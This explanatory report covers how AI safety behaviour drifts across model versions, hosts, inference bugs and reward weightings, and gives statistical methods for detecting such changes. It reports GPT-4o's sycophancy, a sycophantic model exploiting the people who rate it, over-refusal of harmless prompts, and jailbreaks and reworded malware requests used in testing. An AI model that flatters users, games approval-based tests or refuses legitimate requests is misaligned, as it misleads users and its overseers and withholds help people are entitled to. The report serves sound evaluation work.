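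Anthropic uses a different arrangement, called fallback, for Claude Opus 5.5. When a safeguard stops the model from handling a request, an older model takes over. In the benchmark runs described in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5*, when safeguards intervened, Claude Opus 4.8 completed the cybersecurity tasks and Claude Opus 5 completed the tasks in biology and in the development of advanced language models. Anthropic says this probably lowered Opus 5.5's scores.

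The software company Zapier ran one of the benchmarks, AutomationBench, without fallback and counted any intervention by a safeguard as a failure. Turning fallback on or off would also change a measured refusal rate, even if the model and its classifiers stay the same. If a tester sends Opus 5.5 one hundred legitimate security questions and five of them set off a safeguard, the tester records at least five refusals without fallback. With fallback, Opus 4.8 may answer all five, and the over-refusal rate could be zero.

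Fallback could also change the attack success rate. A jailbreak that triggers the safeguard goes to an older model, so the outcome depends partly on how well that model resists. Changing the fallback model would alter the safety behaviour of a service that customers still know as Opus 5.5. Anthropic names the current fallback models in the notes under its benchmark results, but few customers are likely to read those notes.

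### Inference software

Many changes caused by inference software are accidents, so providers cannot describe them in advance. In early August 2025, users began reporting that Claude's replies had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the reports to three bugs in the systems that run the model.

The first bug began on 5 August, when Anthropic's systems sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made it much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. After one request went to the wrong server, the user's next message was likely to go there too, so the bug affected some users much more than others.

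A second bug, which began on 25 August, sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that didn't belong in the reply. Someone asking a question in English might have seen a Thai word in the middle of the answer.

The third bug affected how the software picked each token, and it has the clearest implications for refusals. Parts of the system calculated probabilities at different levels of numerical precision, so they could rank different tokens as most likely, and the most likely token could drop out of consideration. Anthropic had worked around this fault in December 2024. In late August 2025, it deployed what it thought was a proper fix and removed the workaround. This exposed another fault, in which a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens quickly sometimes returned completely wrong results.

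Anthropic said the bugs lowered quality, and it did not report any change in refusals. But the third bug could in principle have changed them. If the most probable opening of a reply is "I can't help with that" and the software discards its first token, the model has to begin another way and may go on to answer. The software could also discard the first token of an answer, and the model may then refuse. The original December 2024 fault appeared at temperature zero, a setting that testers often choose.

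Using a fixed snapshot did not protect users from the problem, because the weights had not changed. Anthropic's own tests also missed it, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, which looks just like ordinary random variation.

Anthropic opened an investigation in late August and made its first fixes in early September. On 9 September, Willison (2025) quoted a short incident notice from the company, which published its full account on 17 September, 43 days after the first bug. The full account left the extent of the problem somewhat uncertain. Anthropic had said in the notice that a bug affected some requests to both Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 from 26 August, but in the full account it confirmed the token-selection bug for Haiku 3.5 and said it had been unable to reproduce it on Sonnet 4.

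### Product defaults

A model can also behave differently because the product around it uses new settings. In spring 2026, users complained for weeks that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identifies three changes.

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. Long thinking had made the program appear frozen. Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April.
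- On 26 March, it released a feature to clear the model's old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, the program kept clearing the reasoning at every later turn, and the model forgot why it was doing what it was doing. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words, unless the task needed more. It removed the line on 20 April.

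Anthropic said that its API was unaffected. Developers who called Claude Opus 4.6 directly kept the old behaviour, while people who used it in Claude Code, under the same model name, did not.

Complaints began soon after the first change, and Anthropic's explanation changed over time. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* describes weeks of complaints that Opus 4.6 "had quietly gotten worse", and speculation that the company was saving computing power for other models. Anthropic denied making changes for that purpose. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, writes that the company at first implied nothing was wrong. Executives later attributed the problems to changes they had made to reduce delays and token use, and said the public changelog had covered both. The full account appeared on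 23 April, fifty days after the first change.

Anthropic had explained the lower default effort to users in a message inside the product, but it had not explained the bug because it did not know about it. A changelog lists the changes a company meant to make. Anthropic could have announced that Claude Code would clear old reasoning after an idle hour, but not that a bug would make it keep doing so at every turn afterwards. Customers can only hope that the company corrects mistakes like this quickly.

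The system prompt line was deliberate, and Anthropic had tested it for several weeks without finding a problem. It found one only when it ran a broader set of tests and removed lines from the prompt to see the effect of each. One test showed a 3% drop in performance. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. The two figures are not comparable, since Anthropic's is the effect of one line on one test and Kennedy's covers defects, security issues and unfinished tasks. Even so, a company looking at the first figure and a customer looking at the second will disagree about whether anything serious has happened.

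Anthropic's account is about coding and contains no figures for refusals, but changes of this kind could also affect safety. A 100-word limit leaves less room for a warning or a careful partial answer. A programming agent that has lost its earlier reasoning may also lose its reason for leaving a certain file alone. Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt and to introduce riskier changes gradually.

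### The same model on different hosts

Customers can often use a model under the same name through several companies, but it may not behave the same way at each. The most direct cause of different refusals is the default content filter that Microsoft's Azure service adds to OpenAI's models. The filter may block a question before it reaches the model, even if the model would answer it through OpenAI's own API.

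A change in numerical precision is harder to notice. When a host stores the weights at lower precision, the model's token probabilities change slightly. The most likely token stays the same for most questions, but if refusing and answering are almost equally likely, say 51% to 49%, the change can reverse which is more likely. At temperature zero, the model would then refuse the question every time on one host and answer it every time on another.

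Abraham and Bucknall found that only one of seven hosts, Together AI, discloses the precision at which it runs each model. Its disclosures show that hosts can publish this information. Together AI serves `gpt-oss-120b`, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, in a compact format called MXFP4. Groq serves the same weights without disclosing the precision. Abraham and Bucknall did not measure refusals on the two services, so the size of any difference is unknown.

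Faults can differ between hosts too. In August 2025, a bug misrouted 16% of Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's own service in the worst hour, but the rate peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. The other two bugs did not affect outside platforms. A tester who checked Claude through Vertex AI would almost certainly have concluded that the complaints were wrong.

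Companies that host open models also decide for themselves which model a name refers to. Groq automatically moves requests for older versions of Llama, Meta's family of open models, to newer ones. Anyone can download an open model's weights and keep them unchanged, but a customer who rents the model from a host depends on the host to keep it the same.

Retirement dates also differ between platforms. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Bedrock listed it until 10 September. Cohere stopped offering `command-r-03-2024` on its own API in September 2025, and Bedrock kept it for another eleven months. These gaps can confuse customers, but they let researchers keep testing a model after its developer has withdrawn it.

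### Complaints without a confirmed change

Users sometimes report a change when the provider says there was none. In August 2024, people complained that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had become less helpful. In a statement quoted by Willison, Anthropic replied that it had "made no changes to the 3.5 Sonnet model or inference pipeline" and that an initial investigation had found no widespread problem.

The users may well have been mistaken. Replies vary by chance, people who have read that a model is getting worse pay more attention to its failures, and experienced users tend to give a model harder tasks. But Anthropic's statement was narrower than it might seem. It did not mention the Claude app's system prompt, and a fault that affected fewer than one request in a hundred, as the first bug of August 2025 initially did, might not have counted as widespread.

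Anthropic's later experience is a reason not to dismiss such complaints. In August 2025 and again in March 2026, it struggled to distinguish early reports from normal variation in user feedback, but eventually found real faults. Even a sincere denial in the first weeks of complaints is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed. The complaints are also weak evidence of a change unless someone has run the same prompts before and after the supposed change.

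The confirmed cases are probably not typical of the changes providers make. Thousands of people could see Grok's public replies, and xAI explained the May and July incidents within four days. Programmers noticed the faults in Claude Code because they used it all day and could see when its code got worse. A stricter classifier for questions about one group of medicines would be much harder to spot. Each person affected would see a polite refusal, probably assume the model had always refused such questions, and have no reason to report it.

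## How training for one purpose shifts safety behaviour elsewhere

Training a model for one purpose, such as sounding friendlier, can also change what it refuses. If the provider's tests don't cover the affected requests, the provider won't know there is a change to announce.

### From reward signals to refusals

In its May 2025 account of the withdrawn GPT-4o update, OpenAI describes two steps of post-training. First, the model learns to imitate good replies written by people or by existing models. In the second step, reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. The signals include whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec, and whether users like it.

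OpenAI says that the choice of signals and their relative weighting shape the model's behaviour, but it does not give a formula. The simplest version is a weighted sum:

R(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + … + wₙrₙ(x, y)

Here x is the user's request and y is a possible reply. Each r is the reply's score on one signal, and each w is the importance the provider attaches to that signal. The w's are settings for the training process, separate from the model weights that training produces. Training pushes the model towards replies with a high total score, R.

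An invented example shows how a small change in the weights w can reverse a refusal. Suppose a provider uses only two signals, rule-following and user approval, each scored from 0 to 1. One user asks the model to forge a doctor's note for a day off work, and another asks how to poison a colleague. The provider at first weights rule-following at 0.6 and approval at 0.4. Users find the model cold, so the provider changes both weights to 0.5.

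| Request and reply (invented) | Rules score | Approval score | Total at 0.6 / 0.4 | Total at 0.5 / 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged note: refuse | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Forged note: write it | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Poison: refuse | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Poison: explain how | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.45 |

Refusing to forge the note scores higher than writing it under the old settings, but lower under the new ones. With these scores, the decision reverses once the importance of approval passes about 0.47. Refusing to help the poisoner scores higher than helping under both settings, so a safety test of blatantly harmful requests would show no difference.

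A model uses the same weights for every request, so training that makes it more agreeable about holiday plans and poems can also make it more agreeable about forged notes, even if the provider used no forged notes in training. Adding a new signal can have the same effect as changing how much the existing signals count (the w's), because each existing signal then contributes a smaller part of the total.

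If the provider's pre-release tests include nothing like a forged note, the provider will see that the model replies more warmly and still refuses the same dangerous requests. It can then honestly write in the release note that the model is friendlier, without knowing that the model has also started forging documents.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o had already been trained this way several times. OpenAI says it released five major updates to the model in ChatGPT after launching it in May 2024, all focused on personality and helpfulness. In its release note of 25 April 2025, OpenAI said the latest changes made the model "more proactive" and better at guiding conversations towards productive outcomes.

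OpenAI later reported more serious behaviour than flattery in the updated model, which also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. The company acknowledged that this could raise safety concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was more open about the flattery than the release note was. The Decoder's report on the rollout quoted him as saying that the update had improved the model's "intelligence and personality" but that the model still "glazes too much", slang for flattering people.

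OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April), it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. For example, a user may give a thumbs-up to a response that calls their business plan brilliant, then regret the praise six months later.

The second explanation, on 2 May, was more specific. OpenAI had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback probably made the problem worse, since people sometimes prefer agreeable replies. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations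 also increased sycophancy in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

This explanation fits the weighted sum well, but OpenAI called it an early assessment. Neither account describes an experiment in which the company removed only the new signal and trained the model again, so we don't know how much each change contributed. The accounts also differ slightly on what was new. OpenAI first described thumbs ratings as a normal part of how it teaches its models, then later described an additional signal based on them. It may have used the ratings in some other way before.

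OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour before launch:

- Offline tests generally looked good, including those for behaviour.
- In the A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it.
- In hands-on testing, some experts worried about the model's tone and style and some felt it was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and was researching emotional reliance and mirroring, in which a model echoes the user. But it had not turned this work into pre-launch tests, so it had to choose between favourable metrics and a few experts' unease. It relied on the metrics, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

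The A/B test was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then used approval to help decide whether to launch it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes how a sycophantic model can exploit quirks in the people who judge it, so that its replies look better without improving. A model that does this will tend to do well in any test that measures approval.

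OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to The Decoder (2025), free users got the old model back first and paying users followed on Tuesday. The Decoder also reported former Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin's comment that sycophancy learned in training is in the model's weights and can't simply be switched off with a prompt. OpenAI's actions are consistent with this, since it used the prompt as a stopgap and then replaced the model.

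Neither account gives refusal rates, so the episode does not show whether GPT-4o also became more willing to answer prohibited requests. The episode does show that training on one kind of feedback can change behaviour that matters for safety, and that a provider with extensive tests can miss the change. The o4-mini version that OpenAI withdrew in June 2025 may be a second example.

### What OpenAI promised and what it did

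After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat personality, deception, hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) and reliability as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for sycophancy, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. These are sensible responses to what went wrong, but most concern internal decisions that outsiders cannot check.

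Outsiders can check the promises about communication. Besides explaining known limitations, OpenAI said it would announce updates to ChatGPT's models "whether 'subtle' or not".

OpenAI has partly kept its promise to announce updates. On 12 May 2025, it listed a change to GPT-4o's system instructions that only made the model more likely to call the image tool when someone asked for a picture. Announcing such a small change shows some effort. But within weeks OpenAI deployed the o4-mini version without listing it, and it was late to announce the January 2026 cut in GPT-5.2's thinking time.

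OpenAI's record on limitations is worse. Only two entries in its *Model Release Notes* between the promise and August 2026 have a section on limitations, both from June 2025. The entry about ChatGPT's voice feature also warns that the voice may occasionally produce sounds resembling advertisements or background music. The entry for o3-pro lists missing features, such as image generation. Neither section mentions refusals, sycophancy or resistance to misuse.

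OpenAI's entries for new models in its *ChatGPT release notes* from October 2026 also do not describe any drawback in how the models behave. The entry introducing GPT-6 to the main chat describes its interactive replies and who could use it. The entry for GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October lists a restriction on processing data within the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI is evidently willing to admit that its products have limits, since it warns in an entry on audio uploads that transcripts may contain errors.

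OpenAI's March 2026 note for GPT-5.3 Instant omitted the safety declines that OpenAI had described in the model's system card. For some other releases, OpenAI may have had no known limitation to report. VentureBeat's article on the launch also reported that the model's answers in Korean and Japanese still sounded stilted, a harmless limitation that the note could have mentioned in one sentence.

### Successive versions of open-weight models

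Outsiders cannot easily isolate the effect of training on a model like GPT-4o, because OpenAI controls the whole system that serves it. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, make this easier. A researcher can run two versions with the same software and settings, and without a hidden classifier or router, so any difference in behaviour comes from the models and the files supplied with them.

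In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three successive generations of four model families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on five public test sets covering truthfulness, social bias and safety. They used 200 questions from each set and presented every question in three ways, for a total of 180 evaluations.

For each test set, Fan and colleagues measured how far a model's average score differed, in either direction, from the previous generation's. The mean difference was 8.00 percentage points. To see how much of this might be due to chance, they simulated scores as if every generation in a family had the same underlying accuracy, and got a mean difference of 2.22 points. The real mean difference was about 3.6 times as large. The simulation treats the three presentations of a question as independent, although a model that gets one wrong will often get the others wrong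 too, so they present the 2.22 as a rough yardstick and do not claim statistical significance.

The newer model scored worse in 19 of the 40 comparisons, so a customer who assumed that an update would at least preserve a model's scores would have been wrong in almost half of this sample.

The mean of 8 points overstates the changes in safety because it includes a test of social bias, on which scores changed by 14.6 points on average. On the two safety tests, the average change was about 6.4 points, still well above the yardstick. One uses XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer program. On this test, Yi improved from 51.6% to 74.7% over three generations, while Qwen fell from 74.2% to 63.7%.

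Post-training is only one possible cause. Successive versions also differ in the text used for the first stage of training, and sometimes in size or in how they split text into tokens. Fan and colleagues found a mean change of 7.68 points even when they compared only versions of the same size. But the last two Yi models came out in the same month as part of the same release, Yi 1.5. One has 6 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and the other has 9 billion. Their scores differ by 8.9 points on average, so two models of different sizes in one release can differ as much as models from successive generations.

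Comparing public releases shows how much behaviour changes between versions, but not how much of the change comes from post-training. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of one base model with different weightings of a single reward signal, then ask both the same questions.

### Stability within model families

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) reached an apparently different conclusion in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, an audit of 21 open-weight models. They found that refusal behaviour was fairly stable within a model family, and wrote that one snapshot seemed "reasonably representative" of the models trained in a similar way. Fan and colleagues recommend testing every materially new release, so a company deciding whether to retest its recipe assistant after an update can't follow both papers.

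Al Hasan and Biswas collected more than 7.1 million written replies from language models and used another model to sort them into refusals, safe answers and unsafe answers. They calculated each model's over-refusal rate and its harmful compliance rate, the share of toxic prompts that got an unsafe answer. The two rates were almost uncorrelated across models (−0.03), so a provider that tracks only one learns very little about the other.

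Some refusals appear to be side effects of safety training. When a user wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, Llama 3 8B declined to respond on the grounds that its reply might seem discriminatory. Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts from ToxiGen, a set of statements about demographic groups, but 16.3% of the harmless prompts about Jewish people. Training against hate speech is a likely cause, though a model's replies alone cannot confirm it.

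The two audits tested the same three generations of Qwen, each with about 7 billion parameters, so their results are directly comparable. OR-Bench, in the last two rows, consists mainly of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, plus a smaller set of toxic requests.

| Measure | Qwen 1.5 | Qwen 2 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest score (Fan and colleagues) | 74.2% | 65.5% | 63.7% |
| ToxiGen score (Fan and colleagues) | 71.3% | 66.0% | 61.7% |
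| XSTest over-refusal (Al Hasan and Biswas) | 2.44% | 3.11% | 0.44% |
| ToxiGen over-refusal (Al Hasan and Biswas) | 3.24% | 2.67% | 3.32% |
| OR-Bench over-refusal (Al Hasan and Biswas) | 0.85% | 2.91% | 0.80% |
| OR-Bench harmful compliance (Al Hasan and Biswas) | 4.30% | 0.33% | 0.16% |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers measured. For their safety tests, Fan and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions and compared the answers with labels derived from the test sets. Al Hasan and Biswas gave a model the requests themselves and looked at its replies. A model can become worse at judging whether a request should be refused while still refusing about as often as before. The written replies are closer to what users see, so they are better evidence about Qwen's refusals.

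Low refusal rates can also change a lot in relative terms. Over-refusal on OR-Bench more than tripled, from about 0.85% in Qwen 1.5 to about 2.91% in Qwen 2, then fell to about 0.80% in Qwen 2.5. All three rates are far below the 40.7% of Airavata, an Indian model in the same audit, but a business whose customers often ask borderline questions would notice the changes.

The audits also used different standards of comparison. Fan and colleagues compared the change between versions with what chance might produce, while Al Hasan and Biswas compared differences within families with differences between families. A family can change a lot between versions and still differ from other families. For example, over-refusal on ToxiGen rose from 6.6% in Llama 2 7B to 17.1% in Llama 3 8B, then fell to 8.6% in Llama 3.1 8B, but all three rates are higher than that of any Qwen model in the table.

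The statistical evidence for stable families is also thin. Al Hasan and Biswas compared those three Llama models with the three Qwen models and got a p-value of 0.07 for over-refusal, meaning that if the two families had the same average rate, a gap at least this large would still appear about 7% of the time. The p-value for harmful compliance was 0.14. Neither result meets the usual threshold of 0.05, and they acknowledge that they had few generations to compare. The harmful compliance rates also depend on which language model sorts the responses. Llama 3.1 8B's rate was 0.11% with one and 1.12% with another, although the two agreed closely on over-refusal.

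A model's size can matter more than its family in how often it refuses requests. Llama 3.3 70B refused only 0.26% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench, a lower rate than any of the three Qwen models in the table, and complied with 4.36% of the toxic ones. Smaller Llama models are much more cautious, so a customer who chose the 70B model on the basis of their behaviour would have been misled.

Even on Al Hasan and Biswas's figures, following Fan and colleagues' advice to retest is therefore safer than relying on a model family's history, which gives only a rough idea of what to expect from similar models. Over-refusal on OR-Bench fell from 11.1% for Llama 3 8B to 3.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, a model of the same size, so anyone relying on the older figure would have overestimated the newer model's rate by a factor of three.

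## How outsiders detect a change in safety behaviour

A customer who retests a model after an update has to distinguish a real change from random variation, usually without help from the provider. Suppose a company runs a household advice assistant and wants to know whether the latest version refuses legitimate questions more often, such as which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. Trying a few questions by hand won't answer this. The procedure below is more reliable and can compare two named versions or one model name on two dates.

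### The procedure

1. Freeze a test battery. The tester writes the prompts once and does not alter a character afterwards. The battery should include legitimate questions that sound risky, plainly prohibited requests, disguised versions of those requests, and attempts to talk the assistant out of its role. Each group gets its own result.
2. Fix the system prompt and the settings, including the temperature, the tools and how long the model may reason. Record them with the model name, the date and the account.
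3. Send each prompt several times, in a new conversation each time.
4. Classify every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer, following written rules, and keep the text of the replies.
5. Compare the two versions or dates prompt by prompt.
6. Rerun the prompts whose classification flipped. Chance causes some flips in any comparison, and many of those will disappear with fresh replies.
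7. Only then read the release notes. A tester who knows that the provider has promised fewer refusals may be inclined to count a borderline reply as an answer.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tested a similar procedure on changes of known strength by training two small open models on medical advice and varying the share that was subtly harmful. The harmful advice made the models more self-interested and more willing to comply with harmful requests. A single score across all the questions would not have shown this, which is a good reason to report each group of questions separately.

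In the same experiment, the reasoning setting changed the results for one model, Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training examples were harmful. With reasoning off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the share of harmful examples grew. A provider that cuts reasoning time to save money could therefore expose a problem that earlier tests missed. Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning both on and off, although nobody knows how large the effect would be in a big commercial model.

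Kaplan also runs a null test, which compares two independent sets of replies from the same model. The difference should be close to zero, and any difference that remains measures the noise. A tester who finds no change between versions should report how large a change the test could have missed.

Step 6 is harder when the tester is comparing two dates under one model name. A tester comparing two snapshots can run the prompts on both again. If the provider has instead pointed the name at a newer model, the older one may no longer be available. The saved replies would then be the only evidence of how it behaved, so the tester needs to collect several replies per prompt before anyone suspects a change.

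### Comparing prompt by prompt

Suppose the company asks two versions of a model the same 300 legitimate questions and gives each question one label per version, based on the majority of that version's replies. For simplicity, partial answers count as answers. The results are invented.

| | New version answers | New version refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Old version answers | 249 | 21 |
| Old version refuses | 6 | 24 |

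Suppose the old version of a model refuses 30 of 300 test questions (10%) and the new version refuses 45 (15%). A test that treats these as two unrelated samples gives a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. But the samples are related, because both versions got the same questions and the new version also refuses most of the questions that the old one refused.

McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the 27 questions on which the versions disagree. If the update had no overall effect on refusals, each flip would be equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. With b flips towards refusal and c flips towards answering, the test statistic is:

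(b − c)² / (b + c) = (21 − 6)² / 27 ≈ 8.3

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. With so few flips, calculating the coin-toss probability exactly is safer. The chance that 27 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 21 to 6 is about 0.6%, so the company has good evidence that the new version refuses more of these questions.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, adapted the test to check whether cheaper ways of running a model reduce its accuracy. One such method lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 0.79 percentage points, and the paired test gave a p-value of 0.000017, strong evidence that the loss was real. They calculate that, in a typical case, ignoring the pairing would overstate the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2, and testers would dismiss real losses as noise.

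Their version of the test checks only for deterioration. A test of refusals should check for both increases and decreases, since a model that refuses less may have become more helpful or more dangerous, depending on the questions.

Kübler and colleagues also recommend dropping questions whose answers are unlikely to flip, because these add cost without helping to detect a change. This advice is only partly right for safety tests. Almost every version of a model will refuse to explain how to poison a colleague, but the question is still worth including because the company would want to know if a version answered it.

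### How many prompts a test needs

The number of prompts depends on the size of the change the tester wants to detect. Suppose the true refusal rates are 10% and 15%. The tester accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the power). On the normal curve, these choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84. For two separate samples, the number of replies needed from each version is:

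n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.15 − 0.10)²

n = 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025 ≈ 680

A tester needs about 680 independent replies per version to tell a 10% rate from a 15% rate. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed, so telling 10% from 12.5% takes about 2,500 replies per version. Rare failures also require large samples. If the share of prohibited replies doubles from 1% to 2%, a tester needs about 2,300 replies per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

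Pairing can reduce these numbers. From the formula that Kübler and colleagues give for the power of a paired test, adapted to look in both directions, the number of prompts is roughly:

N = 7.84 × (share of prompts that flip) / (difference in rates)²

In the invented table, 9% of the questions flipped and the rates differed by five points, so N is about 280. That is less than half of 680, although each prompt still goes to both versions. N is this small only because the versions mostly agree. If their refusals were independent, 22% of the questions would flip, and the tester would need about 690 prompts.

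### Why repeated samples are not independent

The company might try to reach 680 replies by sending 68 prompts ten times each. But if a model refuses a certain question about bleach every time, the tenth refusal adds almost nothing to the first. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ, between replies to the same prompt. It is 0 if the replies are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. With m replies per prompt, the number of independent replies that the sample is worth is:

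effective sample = total replies / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, the company's 680 replies give only as much information as about 124 independent ones (680 / 5.5). The margin of error on a 10% refusal rate grows from 2.3 percentage points to 5.3, which is larger than the difference the company wants to detect. *evalci* (2026), which describes a Python library for comparing models, warns that treating repeated samples as independent understates the error.

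Rewordings of one question cause the same problem. Kaplan writes most questions in six ways but treats each question, not each wording, as the independent unit.

Repeated samples still help to label each prompt correctly. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times across four temperatures. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the majority of the 20 in 92.5% of cases, three replies matched it in 95.1% and ten in 97.8%. A tester with a limited budget should therefore send each prompt a few times and use the rest for new prompts.

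### Detecting that something changed

Running a full battery of tests every hour would cost too much for most testers. Some cheaper methods detect only that a model's output has changed, and the tester can then run the battery to find out how it changed.

The most sensitive of these uses log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These values vary a little between identical requests, so the method averages several requests from each period and calculates:

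S = average over all tokens of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|

To test whether S is larger than chance would produce, the method pools the requests from both periods, splits them at random many times and recalculates S for each split. If very few random splits give an S as large as the original, the model has probably changed.

Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered copies of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained some copies further on real conversations, deleted some weights in others, and added random noise to the rest. They report that the method can detect a single step of fine-tuning, in which one example adjusts the weights once. It works much less well for LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources by training a small set of added weights. In one model, a single LoRA step changed the weights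 about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step.

Hourly monitoring with this method would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. Another method, which compares answers to 100 algebra questions, would cost $332 a year and was slightly less accurate overall.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 live services from ten providers for over four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, and none in the 19 OpenAI services. No provider confirmed a change. When the researchers had asked about earlier suspected changes, two companies did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly. The 37 cases are good evidence that outputs shifted, but not that anyone updated a model, because new hardware or software can also shift log probabilities.

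The method also needs a provider that returns log probabilities, and only 23% of the services reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) offers an alternative that needs only the model's reply. It looks for short prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied, so that at temperature zero the model sometimes returns one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, after which the same token appears every time.

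In tests on nine open models, this method cost about $2.20 a year. Given one altered and one unaltered model, it would rate the altered one as more suspicious about 90% of the time. The researchers found suitable prompts for 78% of 131 live services. The method fails if the provider hides the model's reasoning, because the tester then can't see the first token the model produces. It works best at temperature zero, which some providers don't let customers choose.

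One study monitored 53 services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The researchers later matched one to the public changelog of Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion. The changelog confirmed a change they had already found independently, which is the purpose of step 7 of the procedure.

A third approach compares the style of longer texts. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) had models write thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, then measured features such as length, sentiment and the share of long words. They compared these features across sets of texts using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions. One useful feature was how predictable the texts were to GPT-2, an old language model. The test showed clear differences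 in this feature between texts from different models, and none between two sets from the same model.

These were easy cases, because most of the comparisons involved five old OpenAI models that differed greatly in size and ability. The method also needs a lot of text. The largest sample from one model, 22,000 items, contained about 6.2 million tokens, which would cost roughly $75 at the GPT-4.1 output price that Chauvin and colleagues use. But the method doesn't require log probabilities or a special temperature setting.

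All these methods can miss the changes that matter most for safety. If a provider adds a classifier that blocks only questions about poisons, the reply to "x" and the fictional hotel reviews will stay the same. New hardware may also set off an alarm without changing any refusals. The company should therefore run its test battery on a regular schedule as well as after alarms.

### Random variation and rewording

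By chance alone, a model may refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on another. In Larsen's tests, 18–28% of the harmful prompts, depending on the model, got more than one classification across 20 runs. Even at temperature zero, 5–12% did. One cause is small rounding errors in the hardware, which can change the result when refusing and answering are almost equally likely.

Replies to borderline requests changed classification most often. In Larsen's results, 89% of requests about copyrighted material were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 replies to a request had the same classification. None of the 15 self-harm prompts were unstable. A test set with many copyright questions will therefore show many changes even if the model stays the same. All four models tested were fairly small, and larger ones may be more consistent.

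Small changes in wording can also change whether a model refuses a request. Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, started with about 65 requests, mostly about malicious software, that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had refused, and reworded each one 25 times. Both models refused about 95% of the reworded requests, but the results varied by type of request.

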